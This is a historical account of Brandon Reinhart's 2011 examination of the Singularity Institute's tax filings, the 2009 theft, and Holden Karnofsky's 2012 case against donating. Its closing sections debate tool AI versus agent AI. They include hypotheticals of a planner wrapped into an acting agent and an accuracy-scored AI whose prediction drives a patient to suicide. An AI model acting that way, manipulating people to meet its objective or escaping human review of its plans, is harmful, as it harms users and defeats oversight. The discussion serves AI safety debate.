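# Brandon Reinhart's 2011 examination of the Singularity Institute and the early donor scrutiny around it

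## The Singularity Institute and what a donor could know in early 2011

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In April 2011 Brandon Reinhart, a reader of the online rationality forum Less Wrong, examined eight years of the institute's tax returns and posted his findings. He had no tie to the institute and had never given it money, but wanted to know whether he should. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities for donors, published a much harsher assessment on the same forum, based on different evidence.

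### The institute and its work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Its first aim was to speed up the development of advanced AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that such AI could endanger everyone, and the institute began working to prevent that.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) summarizes the reasoning. Machines overtake people in one field after another, and eventually one of those fields will be the design of AI. A machine that is better than its makers at designing AI can improve itself repeatedly, and could quickly become vastly more intelligent than any person. The institute called this an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on the machine's goals. The benefits could be enormous if those goals are stable and good for people, but otherwise people would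 have to contend with something far more capable than themselves. The institute wanted to work out how to build "Friendly AI", its term for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people, before somebody built a highly capable AI without such goals.

In 2011 the institute worked from four apartments in downtown Berkeley, California. Its research papers were mostly theoretical. They included *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), on whose wishes such an AI should follow, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), on how an ideal agent should choose. Much of the institute's other work was outreach and community building. The Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on future technology, began at Stanford in 2006 with the help of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It was free until 2008, when the institute started charging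 for tickets and taking sponsors, and by 2011 it drew about 1,000 people. The website Less Wrong, which the institute helped found in 2009, had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 20 cities.

The newest of the main activities was the Visiting Fellows Program. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) described how 15 Less Wrong readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards, working on projects to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or future). The institute now wanted more fellows, on a rolling basis. Some fellows wrote papers for philosophy and computing conferences. The program was cheap to run, at about $15,000 a month by the institute's estimate in a February interview with GiveWell (2011). Most fellows received room and board but no pay.

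On this list, only the papers address the problem directly. The institute's own plan puts the Summit and Less Wrong under mobilising people and resources. There is nothing wrong with that in a young field with hardly anyone in it, but it means a donor could learn very little about progress on Friendly AI from high attendance at the Summit.

### Form 990

US charities are mostly exempt from income tax, and in return most of them file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year. The IRS redesigned the form for the 2008 tax year, and its *Forms 990, Moving From the Old to the New* (2008) explains the new version part by part. The eleven-page core form opens with a summary that compares the year's figures with the previous year's. It then gives the three largest programs with the cost of each, the pay of officers and directors, revenue by source, spending by type, and a balance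 sheet. A new part on governance covers the make-up of the board, its policies on things like conflicts of interest, and any "material diversion" of assets, meaning theft or misuse. The charity reports all of this itself, but an officer must sign the form under penalty of perjury, which gives donors some assurance that it is accurate.

A small charity may file Form 990-EZ instead of the full Form 990. The short form also covers income, spending, the balance sheet, programs and officers, but it groups all spending into seven lines, including one for "other expenses", and has no separate part on governance. For 2007, a charity could use it only if it had less than $100,000 in receipts and less than $250,000 in assets. The IRS raised those limits to $1 million and $2.5 million for 2008, to ease charities into the new full form, then lowered them in two steps to $200,000 and $500,000 from 2010.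 The institute filed the short form for 2002 to 2004, the full form for 2005 to 2007, the short form again for 2008 and the full form for 2009. The changing limits probably explain the return to the short form for 2008, which gave donors less information about that year than about 2007 or 2009.

A charity must let anyone inspect each of these returns for three years, but it need not reveal its donors' names, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. Older returns are on websites such as GuideStar. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Reinhart lists one for every year from 2002 to 2009 and mentions no obstacle except that GuideStar requires readers to register. Returns become available late, so the newest one he could get in April 2011 covered 2009.

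A Form 990 does not measure whether a charity's work did any good. The closest it comes is the description of programs. Draft guidance in the IRS's *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts III) Instructions* (2008) tells charities to be specific and to count activity, such as clients served, days of care, events held, and publications issued. Where the output is intangible, as with the IRS's own example of research, the charity only has to describe its objective for the year and for the longer term. A research charity can therefore fill in that part correctly without mentioning any results.

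GiveWell had grown frustrated with the form years earlier. It wrote *Don't talk to me about the Form 990* (2007) after searching the returns of hundreds of charities for some that worked in Africa. About 95% of the time, international charities' returns did not even name the countries where they worked. Yet most charity evaluators, including the well-known Charity Navigator, used nothing else. The post predates the form's redesign, which added a schedule for activities abroad, so that particular complaint may be out of date. The general complaint about relying on the form has held up better, since the IRS's current *Instructions for Form 990-EZ* still warns charities that some members of the public have little or no other information about them.

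The institute also offered little beyond its tax returns. In August 2011, its to-do list still included posting its Form 990s on its website and publishing audited accounts and a conflict-of-interest policy.

### Four questions for a donor

People who ask whether a charity is "any good" may be asking any of four questions, and a charity can do well on one but badly on another.

Form 990 is most useful for checking whether a charity's money is accounted for. Suppose a village library fund starts the year with $5,000, takes in $40,000 and spends $38,000. It should have $7,000 left. If its return shows $2,000, the missing $5,000 could be a typing error or theft. A donor can find the gap with arithmetic alone, but explaining it usually means asking the charity.

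A charity can account for every cent and still not spend the money on its stated programs. For example, a charity that promises to repair wheelchairs might spend $85,000 of its $100,000 on a gala dinner. Its tax return will often show this, but not always, because the charity itself decides which heading each cost goes under. It could list the dinner as a program by calling it "public education about disability". The IRS tells charities not to list fundraising as a program unless it also serves their purpose in a substantial way. That leaves room for disagreement about events like the Singularity Summit, which was part outreach and part fundraiser.

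A charity's tax return doesn't show whether its programs achieve anything. A tutoring charity might spend all its money on tutors and truthfully report that it taught 300 children. If those children read no better at the end of the year than similar children who had no tutor, the charity has achieved nothing, but its return looks the same as if the tutoring had worked. The donor needs that comparison, or some other test against the outside world, and has to get it elsewhere. This was harder with the Singularity Institute, because it existed to prevent a disaster that lay in the future, if it was coming at all, so donors in 2011 couldn't measure its success by a fall in the number of disasters.

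A donor can't tell whether an organisation is the right one to fund by examining it alone. The donor also has to judge whether its goal is worth funding and who else is working towards it. For example, a charity that breeds blight-resistant potatoes might keep its books in order, spend its money on the greenhouse, and produce plants that resist the blight. A donor might still decline to fund it because blight is a minor problem in that region, or because a university with a hundred times the budget is two years ahead.

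### What outsiders had said

Most of the outside criticism on record before 2011 was about the institute's ideas. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote two detailed critiques. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected first to the politics. The institute expected any government regulation of AI to be unworkable, but was reassured that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get safety right. Hibbard answered that the corporations and governments that owned the machines would choose the goals, not the researchers. He expected them to choose profit and power unless a public movement forced through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

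He also complained that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich builder could interpret them however it liked. He thought the full definition of friendliness was no better, because only a machine that was already superintelligent could work out what it meant, and nothing definite would guide the machine until then. The institute replied and asked Hibbard for a draft of the regulation he had in mind, which he wrote.

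By the second critique, Yudkowsky had a new proposal, Collective Volition, in which the machine would work out what humanity as a whole would want on further reflection and act on it. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that the undefined words were gone but doubted that the prediction would converge on a single answer. He also criticized the institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's main goal would stay the same while the AI changed, both because the institute had published no details and because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The appeal to Gödel is weak because the theorem shows that some true statements have no proof within a given system, not that this would be one of them. The complaint about missing details was fairer and more useful to a donor.

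Hibbard also found it hard to imagine the institute building true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project. This is the potato breeder's problem, and it bears directly on whether the institute was the right organisation to fund. But it concerns the institute's position relative to companies and governments, and neither critique discusses its accounts, staff or management.

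The best-known objection of 2010 also concerned the theory. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and one of the institute's advisers, had written about his own AI project and received hostile comments from people influenced by the institute. In October 2010 he replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He was rejecting the idea that anyone who built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, without first proving it safe would very probably bring about the end of humanity. GiveWell had begun asking the staff about money and plans, but Karnofsky did not give his verdict until more than a year later.

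The remaining source was the institute's tax returns, which few people on Less Wrong seem to have looked at. On 24 April 2011 the pseudonymous writer gwern posted *Are Girl Scout Cookies Deliciously Evil?* there, admitting that it annoyed him when people asked questions about the institute that its filings would have answered. The post introduced his longer essay, *Girl Scouts & Good Corporate Governance*, which he meant to show how to investigate a charity without waiting for GiveWell to do it.

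Gwern suspected that rising cookie prices were feeding a bloated head office. He picked three measures: administrative overhead, the share of girls who enrol, and the use of the camps. Before looking at any return, he wrote down what he would count as bad signs, such as a chief executive paid more than $300,000, or staff moving between the Girl Scouts and the two bakeries licensed to make the cookies. Then he read the 2009 Form 990 line by line. The chief executive had received about $498,000, and the organisation had a $17 million deficit. But the royalties he took to be the cookie money came to only $8.1 million, against what looked like $32 million in membership dues. The executives were highly paid, but not out of cookie money. Gwern called this an equivocal way of being right and admitted that he had fallen for a good story.

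It is honest work, and it shows the limits of the method. He could not make sense of several lines of the form, and he set the camps aside as too hard to research. He also remarked that a charity for building character is harder to judge than one fighting polio, which can point to falling death rates. From the return he could say a good deal about pay and deficits, but almost nothing about whether the girls were better off.

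Gwern left the institute's own tax returns as "an exercise for the reader". In the comments, one reader who had checked GuideStar asked about approximately $118,000 that a contractor had misappropriated. Reinhart published his first article on the institute's finances two days after gwern's post.

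## What Reinhart found in the tax filings

Reinhart examined the institute's accounts because he wasn't sure whether to give it more money. He had read about the Visiting Fellows Program and then about a planned "rationality boot camp", a course in clearer thinking, and had pledged on Less Wrong to pay for one person's place at a shorter version of it. Gwern's post on the Girl Scouts showed him that he could look into the institute himself, so he downloaded the eight returns, copied the figures into a spreadsheet and shared it.

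Reinhart concluded from the figures that donating to the institute was valuable. Near the top of *SIAI—An Examination*, he warns readers that he can't hide this belief in his writing and says he wants to give them the information to decide for themselves. The warning is useful because his enthusiasm does show, mostly in the passages where he has the least data.

### A draft corrected in public

Reinhart posted a first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), on 26 April. He put question marks after his more alarming headings ("Filing Error 2?", "Theft?") and asked somebody else to verify the two filing errors. The draft drew 91 comments. By 2 May he had posted the full version, and he asked people to use it instead because the draft contained some misinformation.

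One of the draft's mistakes concerned Yudkowsky's pay. Reinhart had found $83,934 listed under program accomplishments and took it for money paid to Yudkowsky on top of his salary. Yudkowsky denied this. The confusion likely arose because the full Form 990 presents the same spending twice, once by type and once by program. A researcher's salary appears both as pay and as part of the research program's cost, so adding the two greatly overstates what the researcher earns. Reinhart left the claim out of the full post, where he notes that the $101,577 cost of the 2007 Summit is likewise spread over several parts of the return.

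A second correction followed the full post. The 2009 return listed Yudkowsky's salary as about $95,000, which looked like a raise. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company, Paychex, had mistakenly paid him for January 2010 in the 2009 tax year, and that his salary had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. If the $95,000 covered thirteen months, he was earning about $88,000 a year. Reinhart added the explanation to his post and noted that it could be checked against the 2010 return, which should show one month less of Yudkowsky's salary.

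### Income, reserves and pay

The institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008, when it seemed to Reinhart to be using up a surplus from 2007. Even so, its assets would not have covered a year's spending. He thought it should aim for a full year's reserve in case donations fell.

Most of the money came from a few people. Donations had grown steadily, with a marked rise from 2006 as large donors arrived. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart found these figures in the 2009 return, which listed major gifts from several earlier years. Members of the institute told him that it had more donors in 2010 than in any previous year, but he expected the institute to keep relying on large donors.

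That dependence makes the run of surpluses less impressive than it sounds. When one person can give $125,000 to an organisation this small, a year may end in surplus only because a cheque arrived in December rather than January. Reinhart had feared that the institute habitually spent more than it took in, and the surpluses do show that it didn't.

Reinhart was also pleased that officers' total pay was falling, which he took as a sign of careful management. From 2002 to 2005 the institute had paid Yudkowsky through research grants. According to the returns, no public funds went into these grants because he was also an officer. In 2006 the institute began paying its officers salaries. Their total pay jumped that year, then fell steadily while donations and programs grew, although Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20% in 2008. The decline may have been a sign of careful management, but Yudkowsky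 was also the institute's best-known researcher, so lower pay for officers could mean less research rather than less overhead.

Reinhart defended Yudkowsky's salary by pointing out that a software developer could make a fair amount more in private industry. One commenter had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially good programmer and wanted Reinhart to qualify the claim with "probably". Another thought Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, was paying himself too little at $52,000. Yudkowsky himself answered that a smaller income would take time and energy he could otherwise spend on the mission. This is a better argument than the comparison with programmers, but it would persuade only donors who already think his time is well spent.

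The Summit had cost more each year, but ticket sales and sponsorship had kept pace, and in 2010 it made money. Reinhart called this a significant achievement, since a profitable conference can help fund other work. It is one of his most important findings, but the newest return he had covered 2009, so he must have learned of the 2010 surplus from another source, presumably the institute's staff.

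### Two sums that did not add up

Reinhart checked whether each year's closing balance followed from the year's figures and matched the next year's opening balance. He found errors in two places. The 2004 return gives a closing balance of $32,445.76, but he expected $32,450.41. He called this a typo of $4.86, although his two figures are $4.65 apart. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the 2005 return opens with the amount he expected.

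The other gap was far larger. Going by the 2005 return, the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but the 2006 return has it starting with $95,105:

$165,284 − $95,105 = $70,179

Reinhart noticed that the 2005 return also estimates program services at $72,000. He concluded that the institute had left most of that spending out of its 2005 expenses, which made the closing balance too high, and that the 2006 return started from the correct balance. He wrote that the money was not missing, because the later returns add up.

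Reinhart is probably right. The amounts are close, and leaving out a block of expenses is an easy mistake. But they differ by $1,821, and the later returns only show that no further gap opened after 2006. Those returns would add up just as well if the $70,179 had gone missing in 2005. Someone at the institute with the old bank statements could have settled the question. Reinhart was in touch with the staff about other things, but he doesn't report an answer from them on this.

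### The theft

The 2009 return also disclosed a theft of $118,803. Reinhart wrote two sentences about it, saying that it had left the year-end balance lower than expected and that the institute was pursuing restitution. Donors were lucky that the institute had gone back to the full form that year, because that form asks about diverted assets.

Readers wanted to know what had happened and what would prevent a repeat. A commenter who knew some of the details replied that board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. Most of the board was new, and it now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. The institute had also pressed criminal charges instead of suing, to deter others.

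This didn't satisfy everyone. One reader found it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation devoted to protecting humanity had fallen victim to such a mundane risk, and worried that it was now keeping quiet out of embarrassment. He asked for the police report, the responsible contractor's name and a copy of the contract. Another wondered how an organisation that couldn't protect its bank account would protect dangerous AI code. Others replied that Yudkowsky's AI work was separate from the rest of the institute, and that people more often accused him of being too secretive about it. Reinhart added that the institute wasn't about to build an AGI. These are fair answers about the code, but they don't address the worry that an organisation with weak controls in one year may have them in another.

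Reinhart did not compare the loss with the size of the institute, but Karnofsky (2012) did in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He used the institute's budget for the year, $541,080, and the loss was about 22% of that. He thought a theft that large in such a small organisation pointed to a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He was also bothered that the institute had still not published a satisfactory account of the theft and the status of the case a year after Reinhart's post.

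Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, largely conceded the point. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he blamed the theft on too little monitoring of the funds. He dated it to 2010, although the 2009 return already includes it. Muehlhauser (2012) gave the fullest account that July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He wrote that two former employees had taken the money, whereas readers in 2011 had discussed one contractor. The institute had won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms both sides accept) requiring them to repay all of it, and had so far recovered "several thousand dollars". It had also merged its bank accounts so that there were fewer to watch. At least three staff members now checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither on the staff nor on the board.

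Three years after the theft, nearly all of the money was still missing. The criminal case seems to have failed as well. When someone reposted part of Karnofsky's critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), a reader asked whether the institute had got its money back. Another reader, who had been pointed to Muehlhauser's comment, guessed that the prosecution hadn't worked out. The guess is plausible because stipulated judgments usually belong to civil cases and Muehlhauser mentions no conviction.

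### "Highly efficient"

Reinhart lists four expectations he had before he opened the returns, all of which he says were wrong. He thought the institute was losing money. Having worked with conferences in the games industry, he didn't expect the Summit to be making any. He also guessed that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000 and that the institute lived on small gifts from many enthusiasts. Two of the surprises reflected well on the institute and two did not, but his overall view was favorable, and the allocation of funds struck him as "highly efficient".

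The returns give Reinhart good grounds for saying that the institute could account for most of its money. Apart from the $70,179 and the theft, which the institute itself disclosed, he found no problem more serious than a typo in eight years of balances.

The tax filings are less useful for checking whether the money went to the programs. Reinhart thought a donor could strongly expect most of a gift to go to working staff or to programs such as the Visiting Fellows Program. Nothing in his figures contradicts that. But he couldn't break down the program costs because the returns lump many of them together, so he asked the institute to itemise them.

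Whether the institute was "efficient" depends on what its spending achieved, and Reinhart had only lists of activities as evidence of that. He judged 2009 to be cheaper than 2008, and also more productive because the Summit was larger and the Visiting Fellows Program had begun. He also reproduced the institute's list of ten papers and talks from 2009, four of which were talks at its own Summit. The list shows that people were busy, but a donor would still need someone who knew the field to judge the papers.

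Reinhart argued that media coverage of the Summit makes strange ideas about the future more familiar and less shocking to the public, so experts who were afraid of looking foolish feel free to work on the problem. He added that people at the conference meet others who can help with the work or fund it, and that these benefits are free because the Summit covers its costs. He concluded that losing it would be "a blow to ensuring a safe future".

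Each step is plausible, but he had evidence only for the start of the chain, namely attendance and articles in magazines such as *Popular Science* and *TIME*. He admitted that conferences are hard to evaluate because many of their benefits come later. The institute could have asked people a year afterwards whether they had donated or changed what they worked on. Staff also can't do research during the months they spend on a conference. Muehlhauser later gave more concrete evidence by naming two people the Summit had brought in: Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the singularity. This is real evidence, but two people are not many for a conference that had been running since 2006.

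One commenter on Reinhart's post wanted more analysis of "whether what they do with the money is useful", but thought the post was better than nothing. He said he had reached a different conclusion, and didn't reply when another reader asked why. Someone else proposed tracking the growth of Less Wrong, its web traffic and the institute's media coverage. Those figures would have been easy to collect, but they measure the size of an audience rather than whether the money was put to good use.

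Reinhart didn't compare the Singularity Institute with any other organisation. One reader asked whether the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, could do more to reduce existential risk, and whether it needed money as badly. It is a British organisation and files no Form 990, but another commenter soon found its reports for 2005 to 2010 with a web search. Others discussed whether the Singularity Institute's goal was a good one. One feared its success more than its failure, because a "Friendly" AI that worked as intended might impose a single set of human values on the universe forever.

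### Suggestions, a donation and an unfinished update

"Tax documents can only tell us so much", Reinhart wrote, and he finished with four suggestions for the institute. It should consider moving somewhere cheaper, since its researchers would have to accept below-market pay. It should save more. It should break down its program spending in more detail than the law required, and it should occasionally tell donors what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on. Some commenters resisted the advice about moving, pointing to the institute's contacts in the San Francisco area.

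He credited John Salvatier, another Less Wrong user, with ideas for what to look into next:

- ask GiveWell for advice on analysing the organisation
- find out whether anyone was actively working on the research problems the institute had identified, and with what plan
- ask its members what they would do with more money
- work out how donors could verify the value of the core research in the years ahead

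These questions are better than the ones Reinhart started with, and none of them can be answered from a tax return. A commenter linked to the notes of GiveWell's February interview with the institute, and one reader was less hopeful after reading them. Karnofsky later thanked Salvatier, among others, for reviewing a draft of his critique.

Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged, once he had found an amount his wife could live with. Some years later, after the institute had become MIRI, he reported on Less Wrong that he had sent a donation. He was very impressed with that year's output, "to the extent I am able to be a judge". He said that he couldn't evaluate the papers but that they kept coming, and he thought the concepts for dividing up the safety problem had moved forward. Like his case in 2011, his assessment rested partly on how much the institute was producing.

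The institute saw a chance to raise money. Louie Helm, writing from an institute address, offered to coordinate volunteers for fundraising and asked readers to give through a Facebook page where donations were stuck at $9,606.01. The total soon passed $10,000.

Other readers wanted a similar examination of the finances of Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, which freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. One paying member pointed out that the state of those accounts could be a matter of life and death for members. Reinhart, who belonged to Alcor, offered to look at the accounts later, and several people offered to pay for the work. A post on Alcor's finances appeared on Less Wrong in July 2011. Another post, in September, covered the filings of Edge, a website where scientists and other intellectuals publish essays. A commenter who had enjoyed spending an evening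 on Edge's filings told another reader that the work wasn't hard.

On 13 December 2011, Reinhart added a note at the top of his post saying that an update with the 2010 figures would be ready by the end of the week or sooner. The note is still there, but the list of returns ends with 2009. The 2010 return would have let him check both Yudkowsky's story about the payroll company and the Summit's first profit.

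## GiveWell's inquiry and Karnofsky's case against donating

Karnofsky had started looking into the institute before Reinhart did. GiveWell's readers kept asking what he thought of it, and he first answered in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and found it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of them. But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He had only read two blogs and talked to Vassar by then, so he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

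### The February interview

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows Program, and other staff. According to his notes, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. He asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity. The staff had no immediate plans for more funding, although they said a project to build Friendly AI could later cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky took this to mean that they weren't yet asking GiveWell to send them new donors.

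The institute later seemed to take that answer back. In January 2012 Karnofsky commented under his GiveWell post that the institute's representatives had since implied they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how. Murray ran one program and was not on the notes' list of full-time employees, so he may have been the wrong person to speak about the institute's funding. But Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, also reviewed and corrected the notes, and the answer stayed in.

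Much of the interview was about credibility. Karnofsky suggested that the staff prove their insight into AI by developing something harmless and useful, such as speech recognition or translation software. They replied that publishing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could work against their mission. They also admitted that they had changed course a lot. Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language, Flare, that might have impressed outsiders, but he dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky said he understood and would wait for the achievements.

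### Tallinn and the Google Maps example

The staff did have an endorsement that interested Karnofsky, from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. Karnofsky called him on 10 May 2011, about a week after Reinhart published his full post, and the two later released an edited record of the call and the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

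Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who would try to find a cure even if the timing wasn't ideal. Karnofsky thought the work was premature, like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were clear enough ideas to apply to whatever happened. When Tallinn likened the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

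In the emails, Karnofsky described an AGI that would work like Google Maps. The user gives it a goal, it displays a plan with the likely results, and the user can change the request or ignore the plan. Tallinn thought such a system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a simple "master" program that kept asking for the next step and carrying it out. When Tallinn asked whether this would be an easy way to turn the planner into an agent, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky was more worried that a greedy or malicious person would use the planner to take control of the world, and he didn't expect research on Friendly AI to stop such a person.

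### What GiveWell stood behind

Karnofsky published his full assessment on 11 May 2012. By then GiveWell had launched GiveWell Labs, which was open to charities of any kind, so it could no longer answer questions about the institute by saying that AI was outside its field. Salvatier and Amodei were among the people who reviewed a draft of the post, which links to Reinhart's examination.

GiveWell itself endorsed only the conclusion that it did not currently plan to recommend the institute. Karnofsky's colleagues agreed, but they hadn't necessarily considered each of his arguments, and he asked readers to attribute those only to him. He posted them on Less Wrong rather than on GiveWell's blog.

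Karnofsky also said what could change his mind, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially approved. Muehlhauser approved three, as he explained in the comments under his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, and they totaled 13,940 words. Two of them, his own reply and one by Yudkowsky, answer the arguments about AI.

### A Friendly AI that fails anyway

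Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AGI vastly more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the AGI on, he estimated a chance of over 90% that the outcome would be as bad as one an unfriendly AI would cause.

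Karnofsky saw several ways for this to happen. The formal goals might not match what the programmers meant, or they might match exactly and still lead to a catastrophe nobody had foreseen. The goals might also be safe while the machine's model of the world contained a flaw that appeared only after the machine had changed its surroundings. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be fatal. Complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way, and the first real test of this one would be the launch. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

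In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed about the difficulty and added problems of his own, such as that the idea of Friendly AI might turn out to be incoherent. But he thought that not trying would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI, so even a poor chance of success was worth taking. He therefore thought the objection mattered only if somebody had a safer alternative, and that Karnofsky's tool AI wasn't one. Karnofsky replied that even if tool AI failed, there might be safer approaches that nobody had developed yet.

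Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, asked how anyone could know the 90% figure in advance, and said that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so. He also denied that the institute expected a proof to guarantee safety. In his view, proving that the machine's goals would survive its changes to itself would only make success possible, and most of the work lay in choosing the right thing to prove. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

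Yudkowsky is right that the 90% figure has little support. But his confidence is about a world where wrong guesses carry no penalty, and such a world would provide the feedback that Karnofsky said was missing. It therefore doesn't resolve Karnofsky's worry about the real world. Muehlhauser's point matters more to a donor. A 10% chance of survival would be well worth funding if every alternative were worse, so Karnofsky had to show that one of them was better.

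### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky proposed tool AI. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. The tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver can take another. No part of the program is designed to make the car go anywhere, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

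Karnofsky argued that an AGI built as a tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. People could inspect its reasoning and test a set of goals before giving them to an agent, and it might help so much with Friendly AI that it made all earlier theory obsolete. He also thought people should expect AGI to be a tool by default, since practically all existing software could run as one. He was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea, and he thought the institute was making the danger worse by encouraging people to build agents.

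Yudkowsky answered that tools have hidden dangers too. A program that plans for the whole world cannot check every possible action, so it needs shortcuts, and these affect which plans it finds. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much more capable than Google Maps such a program would have to be. Researchers took about 30 years to establish that solving the cube sometimes requires 20 moves and to write a program that never needs more. A planner that could beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

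Displaying the plan is also harder than it sounds. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may have no way to check that it would work. Scoring the machine on how accurately it informs the user creates another problem. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

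He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent. He also denied that the institute had been negligent for not discussing tools. He argued that prominent AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen tools as the obvious solution, and that each critic seemed to have a different one.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a general AI. If programmers had a workable approximation of AIXI, he argued, they could have it compute a plan, print the plan in readable form and answer questions about the effects, with no code for carrying anything out. They would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, then carry one out by other means and repeat, which would let them learn from experiments. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only pursue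 goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. He added that its internal models might be unintelligible to the programmers.

The exchange weakens Karnofsky's claim that a tool would be safe, but not his claim that it would be safer. A person who reads plans before anyone acts on them will catch some of the bad ones. How many depends on whether that person can understand the plans, which Karnofsky mostly assumed.

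They also disagreed about what people would build. Yudkowsky pointed out that much software already acted without human approval, including stock-trading programs and the stability control in cars. Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this in his post, arguing that a team that reckless wouldn't bother with Friendliness theory either, so the remedy was security. By 2026 AI companies were selling systems that work as agents, writing and running software without a person approving each step. This counts against Karnofsky's forecast that AI would be a tool by default, but it doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools or that the institute's theory would make them safe.

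### How much had to be true

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's work would matter only in a very particular future. AGI would have to arrive in a sudden jump, before narrower AI had improved people's understanding enough to make the old theory useless. The AGI's intelligence and goals would also have to be separate problems. He doubted that they would be, because programmers often judge a system's intelligence by whether it does what people want. IBM's programmers tested Watson, a quiz-playing program, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would. Making a system intelligent might therefore also make it friendly. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

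Muehlhauser replied that the case didn't depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they wouldn't necessarily do things people liked, that research could improve the odds that they would, and that this research should begin early because it might take a long time. The change could be rapid even if no machine ever improved itself, because if the hardware was ready before the software, one AI could become 10 billion as fast as people could copy it. He also said the institute wanted a team of experts whose job included working out which research would stay relevant, rather than betting on one design.

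This makes the case for studying AI risk depend much less on one scenario. It strengthens the institute's own case less, because a donor could accept all of it and still ask why these particular people should do the research.

### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky knew that his next points could seem personal, but he had to judge the institute's people because it wasn't repeating something that had worked before. The reposted part of his critique, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, begins with the institute's arguments. The institute had published an enormous amount and wanted to raise awareness of AI risk, yet he had never seen it clearly answer his three objections. Muehlhauser agreed that its arguments were often vague. He blamed a shortage of money and qualified writers, and said there were too many possible objections to answer them all.

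Karnofsky also thought that claims this important should have won more impressive supporters if the institute had argued them well. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil. After watching both speak at Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute, because Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and Kurzweil seemed to expect transparency and strong institutions to keep people safe. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get them.

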